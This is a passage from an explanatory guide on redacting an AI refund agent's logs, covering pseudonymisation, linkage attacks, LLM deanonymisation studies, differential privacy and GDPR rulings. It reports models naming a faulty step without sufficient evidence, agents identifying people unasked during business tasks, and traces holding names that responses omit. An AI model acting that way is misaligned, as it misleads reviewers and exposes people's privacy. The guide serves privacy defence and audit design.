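Changing the pseudonyms for each execution made linking much harder in the reconciliation workflow but hardly at all in the aggregation workflow. Digests may be part of the reason, since identical data produce identical digests whatever the pseudonym, but the researchers did not measure their effect separately. The scores probably overstate the risk for a log like the retailer's, because linked executions in the test shared their input data as well as their customer, whereas Brandt's three refunds concern three different orders.

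The result also depends on what the attacker looks for. When the comparison facts included a pseudonym that stayed the same throughout the study, a program that compared all the text scored between 0.77 and 0.79, while one that looked for identifier-like strings scored at least 0.997 on the same exports. As with the search for addresses, the weaker test alone would have made the exports look safer than they were.

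Counts can identify people even when there is no string to match. Xu and colleagues told an attacker how many records each of the 32 candidates had, and every export included the number of records that the workflow's filter had selected. By comparing these counts, the attacker uniquely identified the requested customer in 97 of 240 executions under each of the 15 policies, including metadata-only. At the retailer, a tool result such as "37 orders found" could point to Brandt for anyone who knows how often Brandt shops there.

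Removing seven counters of records, bytes and keys from the comparison-fact export stopped this attack completely, and the original diagnostic program still produced all 210 correct outputs. The researchers did not test how well the second program would work without the counters, or whether the executions could still be linked.

These results come from scripted workflows and planted faults, with a short list of permitted repairs. A smaller check of 144 executions showed the same pattern using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that followed written instructions and called the tools itself. With comparison facts, the diagnostic program found all 36 ownership faults and the matching program identified nobody. With pattern rules or field deletion, the diagnostic program found none of the 36 faults. The matching program identified 113 of the 144 customers after pattern rules and 137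 after field deletion. After field deletion, the model's explanations, its tool arguments and the tools' responses were enough to expose the customer in 127 executions. A larger model might write very different traces, but it would also have to pass identifiers to its tools.

### Finding where an error began

Reviewers often need to know which step caused a failure, but redaction can remove that information while leaving the failure obvious. Suppose an agent picks order 88231 instead of 88213. Both orders exist, so every later step runs without an error until a final check finds that the wrong customer was paid. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted similar faults in 216 simulated traces by having one component choose a valid reference to the wrong record. They added 96 traces without faults and asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to detect each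 failure and name the step that introduced it.

The models identified the right step in 34% to 97% of cases when given complete traces. With only metadata, or only the general fields in OpenTelemetry's format, they still detected almost every failure but found the right step in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always chose the later step where the wrong record changed. Metadata helped far more in the test by Xu and colleagues because a fault such as an incomplete read shows up in the metadata at the stage where it occurs, for example as an unusual setting or count.

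When Zhu and Pu removed only the chosen reference and its type, every model's accuracy fell to zero. This is partly because the test paired each faulty trace with another in which the same error began elsewhere, and the two were identical without the chosen reference. But the models also did badly on 218 traces of failures from public agent systems, where they found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of the complete traces and in none after the researchers blanked out all the content.

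Blanking out all content is much more drastic than replacing identifiers with pseudonyms, which Zhu and Pu did not test. If the retailer replaced each order number with the same pseudonym throughout the execution, a reviewer should still be able to see where the wrong order first appeared, and therefore whether Moreau mistyped the number or the agent misread it.

An automated reviewer may also blame a step without good evidence. Zhu and Pu gave the models detailed traces that fitted two different origins equally well and told them to answer that the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single step every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out other explanations before naming a step lowered the rate to 39% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference to DeepSeek or Qwen. The retailer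 should check the original payload before acting on an accusation from a model that reviewed redacted logs.

Removing names affects other reviews very little. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a multi-agent conversation. Replacing names, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers with placeholders barely changed the method's accuracy in most of the nine arrangements of agents, and lowered it slightly in two of the six-agent arrangements.

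### Rewriting the trace

A language model can rewrite the whole trace in more general terms instead of deleting or replacing values. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) does this to protect trade secrets, such as a company's formulas and thresholds, rather than personal data. One model lists what to protect and another rewrites the steps that reveal it. The rewritten traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the details that the researchers considered necessary for an audit, such as tool names and final answers, but they also kept 29.4% of the secrets.

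Human ratings of the traces were less favorable than those percentages. Two raters gave 50 rewritten traces an average of 6.48 out of 10 for usability in an audit. On their scale, 5 or 6 means a reader can roughly follow the agent but cannot locate specific errors, and 7 or 8 means the main steps are clear but some details are missing.

Two features of RedAct would be dangerous in an audit log. It instructs the model not to show where it has hidden something, so that the text reads naturally. It also inserts invented actions into some traces, such as a check of the computer's software with a made-up result, so that the owner can later detect whether someone trained a model on them. A reviewer would see steps that the agent never took and would not notice the gaps. An audit log instead needs a visible label giving the type of every removed value, and no additions.

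### Redacting before or after the agent acts

Redacting the data an agent works with can affect its work, unlike redacting a copy of the trace after it has finished. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that masked unnecessary personal data in the messages between agents and in their shared memory. Across 120 scenarios, leaks through these channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In another 50 scenarios, under strict settings that stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, they completed only 35% to 65% of tasks.

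The retailer's agent has to see Brandt's order to refund it, so some redaction must wait until the export. But the filter's results suggest that agents often share more than they need to. If the refund agent calls a courier's tool to check the damage, it can send the parcel number without Brandt's message, which keeps the remark about the hospital from the courier and out of the record of that call.

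### Testing an export

Xu and colleagues recommend checking encoded identifiers, counts and linkage separately, and testing repairs with both the intended program and an independent one. The retailer can do a small version of this with invented customers:

1. Run the agent on a few dozen invented refunds and plant errors in some of them, such as a swapped order number, a payment to the wrong customer or a missing approval.
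2. Give the exports to a reviewer who does not know which ones contain errors, and preferably also to one who had no part in choosing the fields. Record which errors each of them finds and whether they name the right step.
3. Decode the links and base64 strings in the exports, undo spelled-out addresses, and search for every invented name, address and account number, including parts of them.
4. Give a colleague the list of invented customers with their numbers of orders, and ask them to match customers to exports.
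5. Ask the same colleague to find exports that concern the same customer.

If reviewers miss an error that they find easily in the original trace, the export lacks evidence they need. Recording how two values compare, or using a consistent pseudonym, may restore it. If the search or the matching succeeds, the retailer has to trace the value to its source and correct the software there, because deleting it from one export won't keep it out of the next.

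## Testing whether the remaining records can be linked to people

People can be identified from an export by what happened to them, even if searches find no names or addresses in it. Suppose the retailer removes all identifiers, pseudonyms and free text from Brandt's record. The record still shows that the agent paid €84.90 to a customer in a certain region at 14:32 on 17 November. Brandt's partner can read the amount and date on a bank statement, find the matching record and learn whatever else is in it. This is a linkage attack, in which the attacker identifies a person by matching a record's details with information from elsewhere.

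### Estimating how many people match

A designer can estimate the risk by working out how many other people fit what the attacker knows. If the details are independent of each other, the shares simply multiply:

```
other matches = other people in the log × share with detail 1 × share with detail 2 × ...
```

Suppose each of the retailer's 50,000 customers has one refund in a 30-day month, and the refunds are spread evenly over the month's 720 hours. An attacker knows the hour of Brandt's refund, then learns its rough amount, which matches 1 in 50 refunds, and then Brandt's region, where 1 in 20 customers live.

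| What the attacker knows | Other customers who match, on average | Chance that nobody else matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 69 | Practically none |
| Hour and rough amount | 1.4 | 25% |
| Hour, rough amount and region | 0.07 | 93% |

None of these details is unusual, but together they single out Brandt about 14 times out of 15. The original record is even more precise because it gives the time to the second. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so someone who knows the exact second from a confirmation e-mail would find only 0.02 other refunds on average.

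Real refunds are not spread evenly over the month. If the refunds desk works eight hours a day on 22 days, the 50,000 refunds fall into 176 hours, and on average 0.28 others match all three details instead of 0.07. The population must also include only people in the log, not all customers. If only 1,000 customers had a refund that month, on average 1.4 others would match the hour alone, provided the attacker knows that Brandt had a refund.

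Dependence between details can change the result much more. *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the hospital and the patient's county in California hospital records. People usually go to a hospital near home, so an attacker who knows the county learns little more from the hospital. If each of the retailer's regions has one delivery depot, knowing the depot adds nothing once the region is known, and multiplying by another 1 in 20 would make Brandt look 20 times easier to single out than is the case.

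The correct method is to multiply by each new detail's share among those who already match. If a delivery van crashed in Brandt's region and half of that hour's refunds came from there, knowing the region would only reduce the 1.4 others to 0.7. Dependence between details can also help the attacker. Large refunds and night refunds may both be common, but if large ones need a supervisor who works during the day, a large refund at 3 a.m. may be the only one.

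A designer who already has a log can avoid these assumptions by having software group the records by the details an outsider might know and count the different customers in each group. If a group contains only one customer, its records might be linked to that customer. The details should include less obvious ones, such as the record counts that Xu and colleagues used to identify customers.

### Searches, films, phones and cards

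Researchers and journalists linked records to people long before language models existed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries, with a number in place of each user's name. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) examined three months of one user's searches. The passage quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) mentions searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people called Arnold. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers.

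Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, wrote a program that searches these data for a person whose tastes an attacker partly knows:

1. It compares the films, ratings and dates the attacker knows with every subscriber's record. Films that few people have rated count for more.
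2. It compares the best score with the second best. If the gap is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, it names the best record. Otherwise it reports no match.

An attacker could single out 99% of subscribers by knowing eight of each person's ratings, even if two were wrong, and the dates of those ratings to within 14 days. For 68% of subscribers, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

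Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved why so little information is enough. Suppose the probability that a stranger's record matches a randomly chosen detail of the target's record is at most p. Among N records, the average number of strangers who match on all of m details is then at most N × p^m. The number of details an attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. If p is 1 in 10, at most 0.05 strangers on average match on six details among 50,000 customers, or on eight details among five million. A stranger's record that closely resembles the target's can still match, but it would give the attacker almost the same information.

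Their test with real outside information was much smaller. They compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found two strong matches. They call this test a proof of concept, and it does not show how many subscribers an attacker could have identified.

Two later studies measured how often a few known data points match only one person. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, used 15 months of phone location data for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the phone mast area where the person was, singled out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little. Uniqueness fell with about the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by about a fifth.

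*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) tested how easily individuals could be singled out in three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of people, and also knowing a rough price raised the chance of singling someone out by 22% on average. The data resemble a refund log, which also has times and amounts.

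### Why a lasting pseudonym makes linkage worse

MIT Media Lab's *Unique in the Shopping Mall* explains that, in the card data, every purchase with one card carried the same random number. Nobody could reverse that number, but it linked the card's purchases together, which made the four points so effective for identifying people.

Suppose every customer of the retailer has three refunds a year on random days, and a neighbour knows the dates of Brandt's three. If customers get a new pseudonym for each execution, the neighbour finds about 410 refunds on each date and cannot tell which are Brandt's. If each customer keeps one pseudonym all year, the neighbour can look for a pseudonym that appears on all three dates. On average, 0.006 other customers would have refunds on the same three dates.

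A lasting pseudonym also makes a single match more damaging, because anyone who recognises one of Brandt's refunds can use its code to find all the others, including new ones until the retailer changes the key. Narayanan and Shmatikov similarly argue that a Netflix subscriber whose history is public cannot safely discuss the same films under a new name, because the details lead back to the old record.

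Staff are easier to identify than customers because there are only 400 of them. Suppose Moreau keeps one pseudonym for a year, and a colleague remembers that Moreau was away for the first two weeks of August. The colleague can look for employee pseudonyms with no refunds in those weeks. If 1 in 50 employees was away for exactly those weeks, about eight pseudonyms would match, and remembering a single refund that Moreau handled would probably be enough to tell which one is Moreau's.

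### What language models have changed

Specialists had to write the Netflix program, and it needed data arranged in columns. Language models can work from ordinary text, and an agent with web search can look for the outside information itself.

In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews in which an AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, and several researchers tested whether the interviewees could still be identified. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used one model to pick out the 24 scientists who discussed published work and another to search the web for the publications. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists and 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew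 the forum users' names but had removed them from the profiles. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used artificial interviews, 822 in all, generated from public facts about real people so that the researchers could check every identification.

| Test | People found (recall) | Guesses that were right (precision) | Cost or time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 24 scientists | 25% | 6 of 7 at the highest confidence | Under $0.50, about 4 minutes |
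| Lermen and colleagues, 33 scientists | 27% | 82% | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues, 338 forum users | 67% | 90% | $1 to $4 |
| Wen and Li, 822 artificial interviews | 47–48% for the five best set-ups | 89–97% of confident guesses by the six strongest | 41 to 258 seconds for the five best |

The results for the scientists depend on the researchers' own judgement, because nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the participants. A match in Li's test means that Li found the publication, which identifies the author of a dissertation but only narrows the choice for a paper with several authors. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

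Wen and Li searched all 1,250 real interviews and found 43 people, or 3.4%, whom a model named consistently in repeated runs. This low figure is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary person, because the scientists had described work that anyone could look up. Professors were also much easier to identify than actors in the artificial interviews.

Lermen and colleagues then built a method for matching two large collections of profiles. One model summarises each person's text, a second turns the summaries into numbers and finds similar ones, and further models choose the best candidate and rate how certain the match is. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the method found 45% of the right accounts at 99% precision, while a version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. The method also linked two halves of a user's Reddit history, separated by a year, for about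 a third of users at 99% precision. So if the retailer kept customers' messages in the log, giving each customer a new pseudonym every year might not stop someone from linking that customer's records across years.

These figures assume that everyone the attacker looks for is in the other collection. Precision falls if most are not. Suppose an attacker finds half the people who are in a log and wrongly matches 1% of those who are not. If only 1 in 100 people on the attacker's list is in the log, a list of 10,000 produces about 50 correct matches and 99 false ones, so about two out of three matches are wrong. The attacker can compensate by accepting only the most certain matches. In the Reddit test, a simpler version of the method found about 9% of the people who could be matched, at 90% precision, even when only 1 in 10,000 had a match.

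*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the older attacks with agents. In a pool of 1,000 Netflix subscribers, GPT-5 found the right one 79% of the time from two imprecise ratings, compared with 56% to 60% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, but both models reached at least 93% with four or more ratings. An agent with web search also identified ten people from 40 AOL search histories. The researchers had chosen these histories because the searches repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or interests.

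Agents can also identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. An instruction not to identify anyone reduced the average to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5, but the models also did somewhat worse on the task.

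The retailer should therefore be careful about what else an automated reviewer can read. A model that checks the refund log and also has the staff rota or web access may name Moreau or Brandt during ordinary work. The model's own trace should also be checked, because it can contain a name that the response omits. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, the model had already retrieved the person's name in 37% of the runs where the response named nobody.

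Masking names gives little protection against such attackers. Wen and Li used Presidio to mask 143 of the artificial interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. Replacing revealing details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but an audit log must not contain invented facts.

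### How much an attacker really knows

Sceptics argue that many of these demonstrations give the attacker unusually good information. Sánchez and colleagues point out that few people could learn the shop, day and price of four small purchases made by someone else. They add that a unique record does not identify anybody until the attacker links it to a source that names the person. In the newer tests, Lermen and colleagues used people who had linked their forum accounts to their real names, and Wen and Li used people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. Both warn that ordinary people may be harder to find.

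This objection holds for a stranger who has only the web, since nothing online is likely to mention Brandt's refund unless Brandt posts a complaint about the crushed box. It is weak for people and companies involved in the events. Mrs Lind knows when the parcel came, and a colleague knows when Moreau was at work. The payment company has the time and exact amount of every refund, so it could match almost the whole log to names at once. A designer should therefore estimate the matches separately for each likely reader, using the details that reader would have.

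Sánchez and colleagues also object that a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the whole population. The card data covered 1.1 million people, probably only part of the country. But *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) estimates that in phone data covering 20 million people, four points would still single out at least 73% of them, and five points at least 90%. The objection hardly applies to the retailer's log, which contains every refund. If the neighbour knows that Brandt had a refund and only one record in the full log matches the details they know, that record is Brandt's.

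The two sides disagree most about whether careful anonymisation can solve the problem. Sánchez and colleagues, who worked with nearly four million hospital records, say it can. Each of those records describes one stay by a few fixed details, such as age and postcode. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, reply that such data bear "no resemblance" to modern records with many details per person, on which these methods fail. A refund log resembles the hospital records if it lists single refunds without a lasting pseudonym, and the card data if it lists a year of refunds under one code.

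### What each defence costs the reviewer

The retailer can make linkage harder by recording less detail, narrowing the scope of each pseudonym or publishing only totals. The table uses the earlier example of an attacker who knows the hour, rough amount and region of Brandt's refund. On average, 0.07 other customers matched those details.

| Defence | What the attacker finds | Review it harms most |
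|---|---|---|
| Day instead of hour | 1.7 other customers | Matching single refunds with the payment system's records |
| Day, and ten amount bands instead of 50 | 8.3 other customers | Checking amounts and spending limits |
| New pseudonym for each execution | Brandt's record, but not Brandt's other refunds | Finding repeat refunds |
| k-anonymity with k = 5 | At least four other records | Investigating unusual refunds |
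| Noisy totals only | No individual records | Any review of a single execution |

Reviewers can still see the order of an agent's steps when times are made coarser, if the retailer keeps the step numbers. Rounding amounts prevents reviewers from seeing that a refund exceeded the price, but the retailer can record whether it did before rounding. It can also set a band boundary at €200 so that reviewers can still see which refunds needed a supervisor.

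Rounding protects people much less when they keep the same pseudonym for a long time. In the card study, de Montjoye and colleagues grouped purchases into periods of 15 days, areas of 350 shops and broad price bands. Knowing four of a person's purchases was then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but knowing ten still singled out more than 80%. If a customer has three refunds a year under one pseudonym, a neighbour who knows only the week of each would be able to narrow the records to that customer and about two others. Using each pseudonym for a shorter time protects customers better than rounding in this case, as long as the retailer checks for repeat refunds before export.

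#### k-anonymity

A set of records is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it occurs in at least k records. To make its records k-anonymous, the retailer merges values, for example days into weeks, and removes any records still in groups smaller than k. With 30 days, ten amount bands and 20 regions, there are 6,000 combinations, with an average of 8.3 refunds in each. Even if the refunds were spread randomly across the combinations, about 3% of them, or 1,700, would be in groups smaller than five. These are the refunds at unusual times and for unusual amounts, which a reviewer looking for errors or fraud most needs to see.

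The groups also have to contain different people, because five refunds to Brandt would satisfy the definition without hiding Brandt. Even then, if all five customers in a group received refunds for medical products, the attacker learns that Brandt bought one without having to know which record is Brandt's.

Narayanan and Shmatikov mainly criticize k-anonymity for requiring the publisher to decide in advance which details an attacker might know. Any refund in a customer's history could be one of those details, so the retailer would have to find five customers whose whole year looked alike, which is hardly possible without removing most of the detail. The retailer cannot apply the method to free text either, because no two customers write the same message about a crushed box.

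#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. A method satisfies it if, for every possible result,

```
P(result with Brandt's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Brandt's data)
```

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, no result is more than about 1.65 times as likely with Brandt's data as without them, so even an attacker who knows everything about the other customers learns little about whether Brandt had a refund.

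For a count, the retailer can achieve this by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution. The average size of the noise is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε. If each customer has at most one refund in the month, the average error is 1 ÷ 0.5, or two refunds. That hardly affects a comparison of how many refunds two versions of the agent paid. But a reviewer cannot use such totals to find out who approved a refund, whether the agent opened the right order or whom to notify. The noise also makes it harder to check that the log is complete, because a noisy total will not exactly match the payment system's.

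Each additional count about the same people weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Ten counts with an ε of 0.5 each give a total of 5, which allows a result to be up to about 148 times as likely with Brandt's data as without them.

Protecting employees takes far more noise. If 400 employees handle 50,000 refunds a month, Moreau handles about 125 of them. To hide Moreau's whole contribution at the same ε, the retailer must add noise with an average size of 250. A monthly total of 50,000 would still be useful, but a count of 40 refunds blocked by a policy check would not.

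## Deciding whether the log is still personal data in law

How easily someone can link a record to Brandt also affects which legal rules apply. Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses personal data must have a legal basis, tell people about the use and keep the data secure, among other duties. These duties don't apply to anonymous data. If the retailer exports its refund log with keyed hashes in place of names, the file can be personal data for the retailer but anonymous for someone who receives a copy.

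Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller of its refund log.

### What the GDPR means by pseudonymisation

Article 4(5) of the GDPR sets three conditions for pseudonymisation:

- Nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information.
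- The organisation keeps that additional information separately.
- Technical and organisational measures prevent people from using it to make the connection.

A customer field that contains an HMAC can meet all three if the key is in a separate service that few people can use. A plain hash fails the first, because a dictionary attack can reverse it. The definition covers the data as a whole, not single fields, so if the customer field contains an HMAC but the closing note names M. Brandt, the retailer has not pseudonymised the record.

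Recital 26, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, can be read in two ways. One sentence treats pseudonymised data as information on an identifiable person if additional information could link the data to that person, which suggests that a keyed hash is personal data for everyone as long as the key exists somewhere. Another sentence makes identifiability depend on the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. On that reading, the hash might not be personal data for someone who has no realistic way to get the key.

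The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree on common guidance, took the first view in *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), writing that pseudonymised data remain personal even if different parties hold the data and the additional information. It also introduced the "pseudonymisation domain", the group of people and systems within which nobody should be able to tell whom the data concern. The controller chooses this group and must keep the additional information out of it. The retailer could include only the outside auditor, or also its own engineers who maintain the log. If it includes the engineers, they must not have access to the key or to the order database, where they could look up order 88213.

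According to Taylor Wessing's *EDPB at a glance* (2025), the EDPB's pseudonymisation guidelines allow a controller to either replace identifiers or delete them, depending on what it needs the data for. Privacy Laws & Business found in *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) that the guidelines leave open how organisations should assess in practice whether their pseudonymisation works.

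The January 2025 text was a draft for public consultation. LaCasse's *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* reports that the authorities began revising it after a court ruling that September. The draft's statement about data in different hands conflicts with the ruling, so anyone who wants to rely on the draft should check whether the EDPB has since replaced it.

### EDPS v SRB

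The ruling concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent to a consultancy labelled with random codes. In 2017 the SRB forced the sale of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It then had to decide whether to compensate the bank's shareholders and creditors, and invited them to comment. They first registered with proof of identity, then answered seven questions in an online form.

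The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random code. In June 2019 it sent 1,104 of them to Deloitte, which had valued the bank's assets for the case. Deloitte saw the comments and their codes, but only the SRB could match the codes to the people who had registered. The SRB kept the codes so that it could prove in court that it had considered every comment, a reason that also applies to an agent's log.

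Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. The SRB replied that Deloitte had not received personal data. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

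The CJEU decided *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) in September 2025. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation's definitions are identical to the GDPR's. The judgment settled three points.

An opinion always relates to the person who expresses it. The EDPS did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of each comment to establish this. Brandt's account of the crushed box is similar and would relate to Brandt even if it contained no private facts.

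Whether pseudonymised data are personal data can depend on who holds them. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could match the codes to people. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, on two conditions. Deloitte must be unable to undo the pseudonymisation while the comments are under its control, and the pseudonymisation must actually prevent it from identifying the commenters by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information. The CJEU reasoned that the recital's test of reasonably likely means would have no practical effect if pseudonymised data were always personal for everyone.

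The EDPS had warned that a controller could use this reasoning to avoid data protection law by sending data to someone without the key. The CJEU answered that the data become personal again if the recipient passes them on and the next recipient may have reasonable means to identify people.

The SRB still lost on its duty to inform. When a controller collects people's data, it has to tell them who may receive it, so that they can decide whether to provide it. The SRB knew who the authors were at that point, so whether it had fulfilled its duty could not depend on whether Deloitte would later be able to identify them. The retailer likewise has to tell customers that auditors may receive their data, even if the auditors will get only an extract that doesn't let them identify anyone.

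The CJEU did not decide whether Deloitte met the two conditions. It sent the case back to the General Court, where the parties withdrew it in December 2025. The EDPS's head of supervision told LaCasse that the office regards the CJEU's judgment as "fully valid and binding", so it remains the standard for similar cases.

The SRB's codes revealed less than many pseudonyms in an agent's log would. Each comment had its own code, so the codes did not show which comments came from the same person. The SRB had also removed duplicates, and Deloitte could not tell whether one person or several had made a given comment. A retailer that gives customers a new pseudonym for each execution is in a similar position, so the judgment helps it more than it helps a retailer that gives Brandt the same pseudonym all year.

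### The EDPB's test for anonymous data

The EDPB applied the ruling in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft it opened for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person or if no one could identify that person. The result can differ between organisations, so the EDPB assesses each one that is likely to have the data.

Information can relate to a person because of how someone might use it. The EDPB gives the example of taxi location data. A company may collect the data to plan better routes, but the data also relates to the drivers because it shows how they perform and when they take breaks. The refund agent's log relates to Moreau for the same reason, even if the retailer keeps it only to monitor the agent.

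Under the EDPB's guidelines, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one example, websites send an advertising company pseudonyms derived from visitors' devices, along with the pages each visitor viewed. The company uses the pseudonyms to build profiles and choose adverts, so the visitors are identifiable to it even though it has no names or addresses.

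Suppose an outside fraud-checking service receives the refund log with year-long pseudonyms and tells the retailer to refuse further refunds to the customer behind one of them. The service does not know who the customer is, but it has singled out a person and caused the retailer to treat them differently. By the reasoning of the advertising example, the service would have personal data. The EDPB does not discuss how this fits with the CJEU's view of Deloitte, but Deloitte was assessing arguments about a valuation, not deciding how to treat the people who made them.

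#### Which means of identification count

A way of identifying people does not count if the chance of someone using it successfully is insignificant in practice. This can be because the law prohibits it, because it is impossible, or because it takes disproportionate time, money and work. The EDPB expects cost to be a weak protection, since most known techniques run on ordinary hardware and AI agents will probably make them cheaper. Tests of web-searching agents by Li and by Lermen and colleagues support that expectation.

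The retailer might make its auditor sign a contract promising not to identify anyone. The EDPB does not treat such a contract as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change it or ignore it. A contract can add to technical protection but cannot replace it. Even a prohibition in law carries less weight if there is evidence that nobody enforces it, that people gain from breaking it, or that people have broken it before in similar situations.

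The EDPB also warns against relying on a lack of motive. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident. An auditor who is Brandt's neighbour could recognise the crushed box without trying.

If the auditor cannot carry out a linkage attack but could easily hire a company to do it, the EDPB counts the attack among the auditor's means of identifying people. Legal access to additional information also counts. The CJEU had earlier held, in a case about the IP addresses of a website's visitors, that information can be personal data if its holder has legal means of obtaining the details needed to identify someone from another party.

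Poor security can also change the result. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company wants to share data with a public authority and keeps the information needed to identify people on its own servers. The data are anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law. But the company's security is outdated, and hackers have broken into its systems before. Someone who intercepted the shared data could probably steal the identifying information too, so the data would be personal for the interceptor. The company decides to improve its security and test again. A retailer that stores its HMAC key on a poorly protected server has the same problem, even if it never shares the key.

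#### Isolation, linkage and inference

Under the guidelines, a controller can safely treat data as anonymous if they meet three criteria. The refund log, with one row per refund and times to the second, would fail all three.

*No Record Isolation* requires that no combination of values in the data is unique to one person. The EDPB defines a record as everything in the data known to relate to the same individual, so the scope of a pseudonym determines how large a record is. Brandt's record is a single refund if each execution uses a new pseudonym, but it includes every refund Brandt has had if the pseudonym is lasting. In either case, the log fails the requirement if it gives the exact second of each payment.

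*No Linkage* concerns whether people could match the data with other sources. Data are likely to pass if nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere and it isn't correlated with similar information about the same person, as with answers to an opinion survey without demographic details. Refund records fail because the bank and the payment company also have records of the transactions.

*No Inference* requires that nobody can use the data to work out something specific about one person that could affect them and that does not follow from general knowledge alone. This also applies to totals. In the EDPB's example, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 together. An internal report shows that a team of five of them earns €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if only Moreau works nights, the retailer could expose Moreau's number of blocked refunds by publishing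 the totals for the whole desk and for everybody except the night shift.

If the data fails a criterion, the controller can still examine whether the people likely to get the data could exploit that weakness in practice. The EDPB calls this the contextual approach. It gives the example of a research institute that has a table of patients' diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Family members who knew that a patient was in the table could look for the diagnosis. But the institute has strong security and considers it extremely unlikely that a leaked copy would reach family members, so it does not count them among the relevant parties.

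Under the simplified approach, an organisation ignores such differences and considers whether anyone could identify a person. This is easier and more cautious, but the organisation may treat data as personal when they are anonymous for everyone who will receive them. Under the contextual approach, it may wrongly treat data as anonymous because it may not know what a recipient can find out.

#### Mixed data and reversible pseudonyms

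One identifiable person can bring a whole dataset under the GDPR. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If some records are personal and the organisation does not handle them separately, it has to treat the entire dataset as personal data.

Suppose the retailer exports 50,000 refunds and removes all the details that would identify customers, except the free text in 20 records. One of those records contains Brandt's message about Mrs Lind and the hospital. The whole export is then personal data unless the retailer separates those 20 records from the rest. Unusual refunds can have the same effect, so a log may not be anonymous even if each record matches several customers on average.

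The EDPB considers some cases clear enough to decide without applying the three criteria. These include data with names or e-mail addresses, and data with pseudonyms that are easy to reverse to find an identifier, such as plain hashes of e-mail addresses.

A controller should also avoid calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, and should document how it tested whether they are. If an assessment relied on a key staying secret and the key leaks, the organisation responsible has to reassess the data and decide whether it must report a breach. Data can also become personal without a leak, as re-identification techniques improve and more information appears online, so the EDPB recommends repeating the assessment from time to time.

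### The refund log in the hands of others

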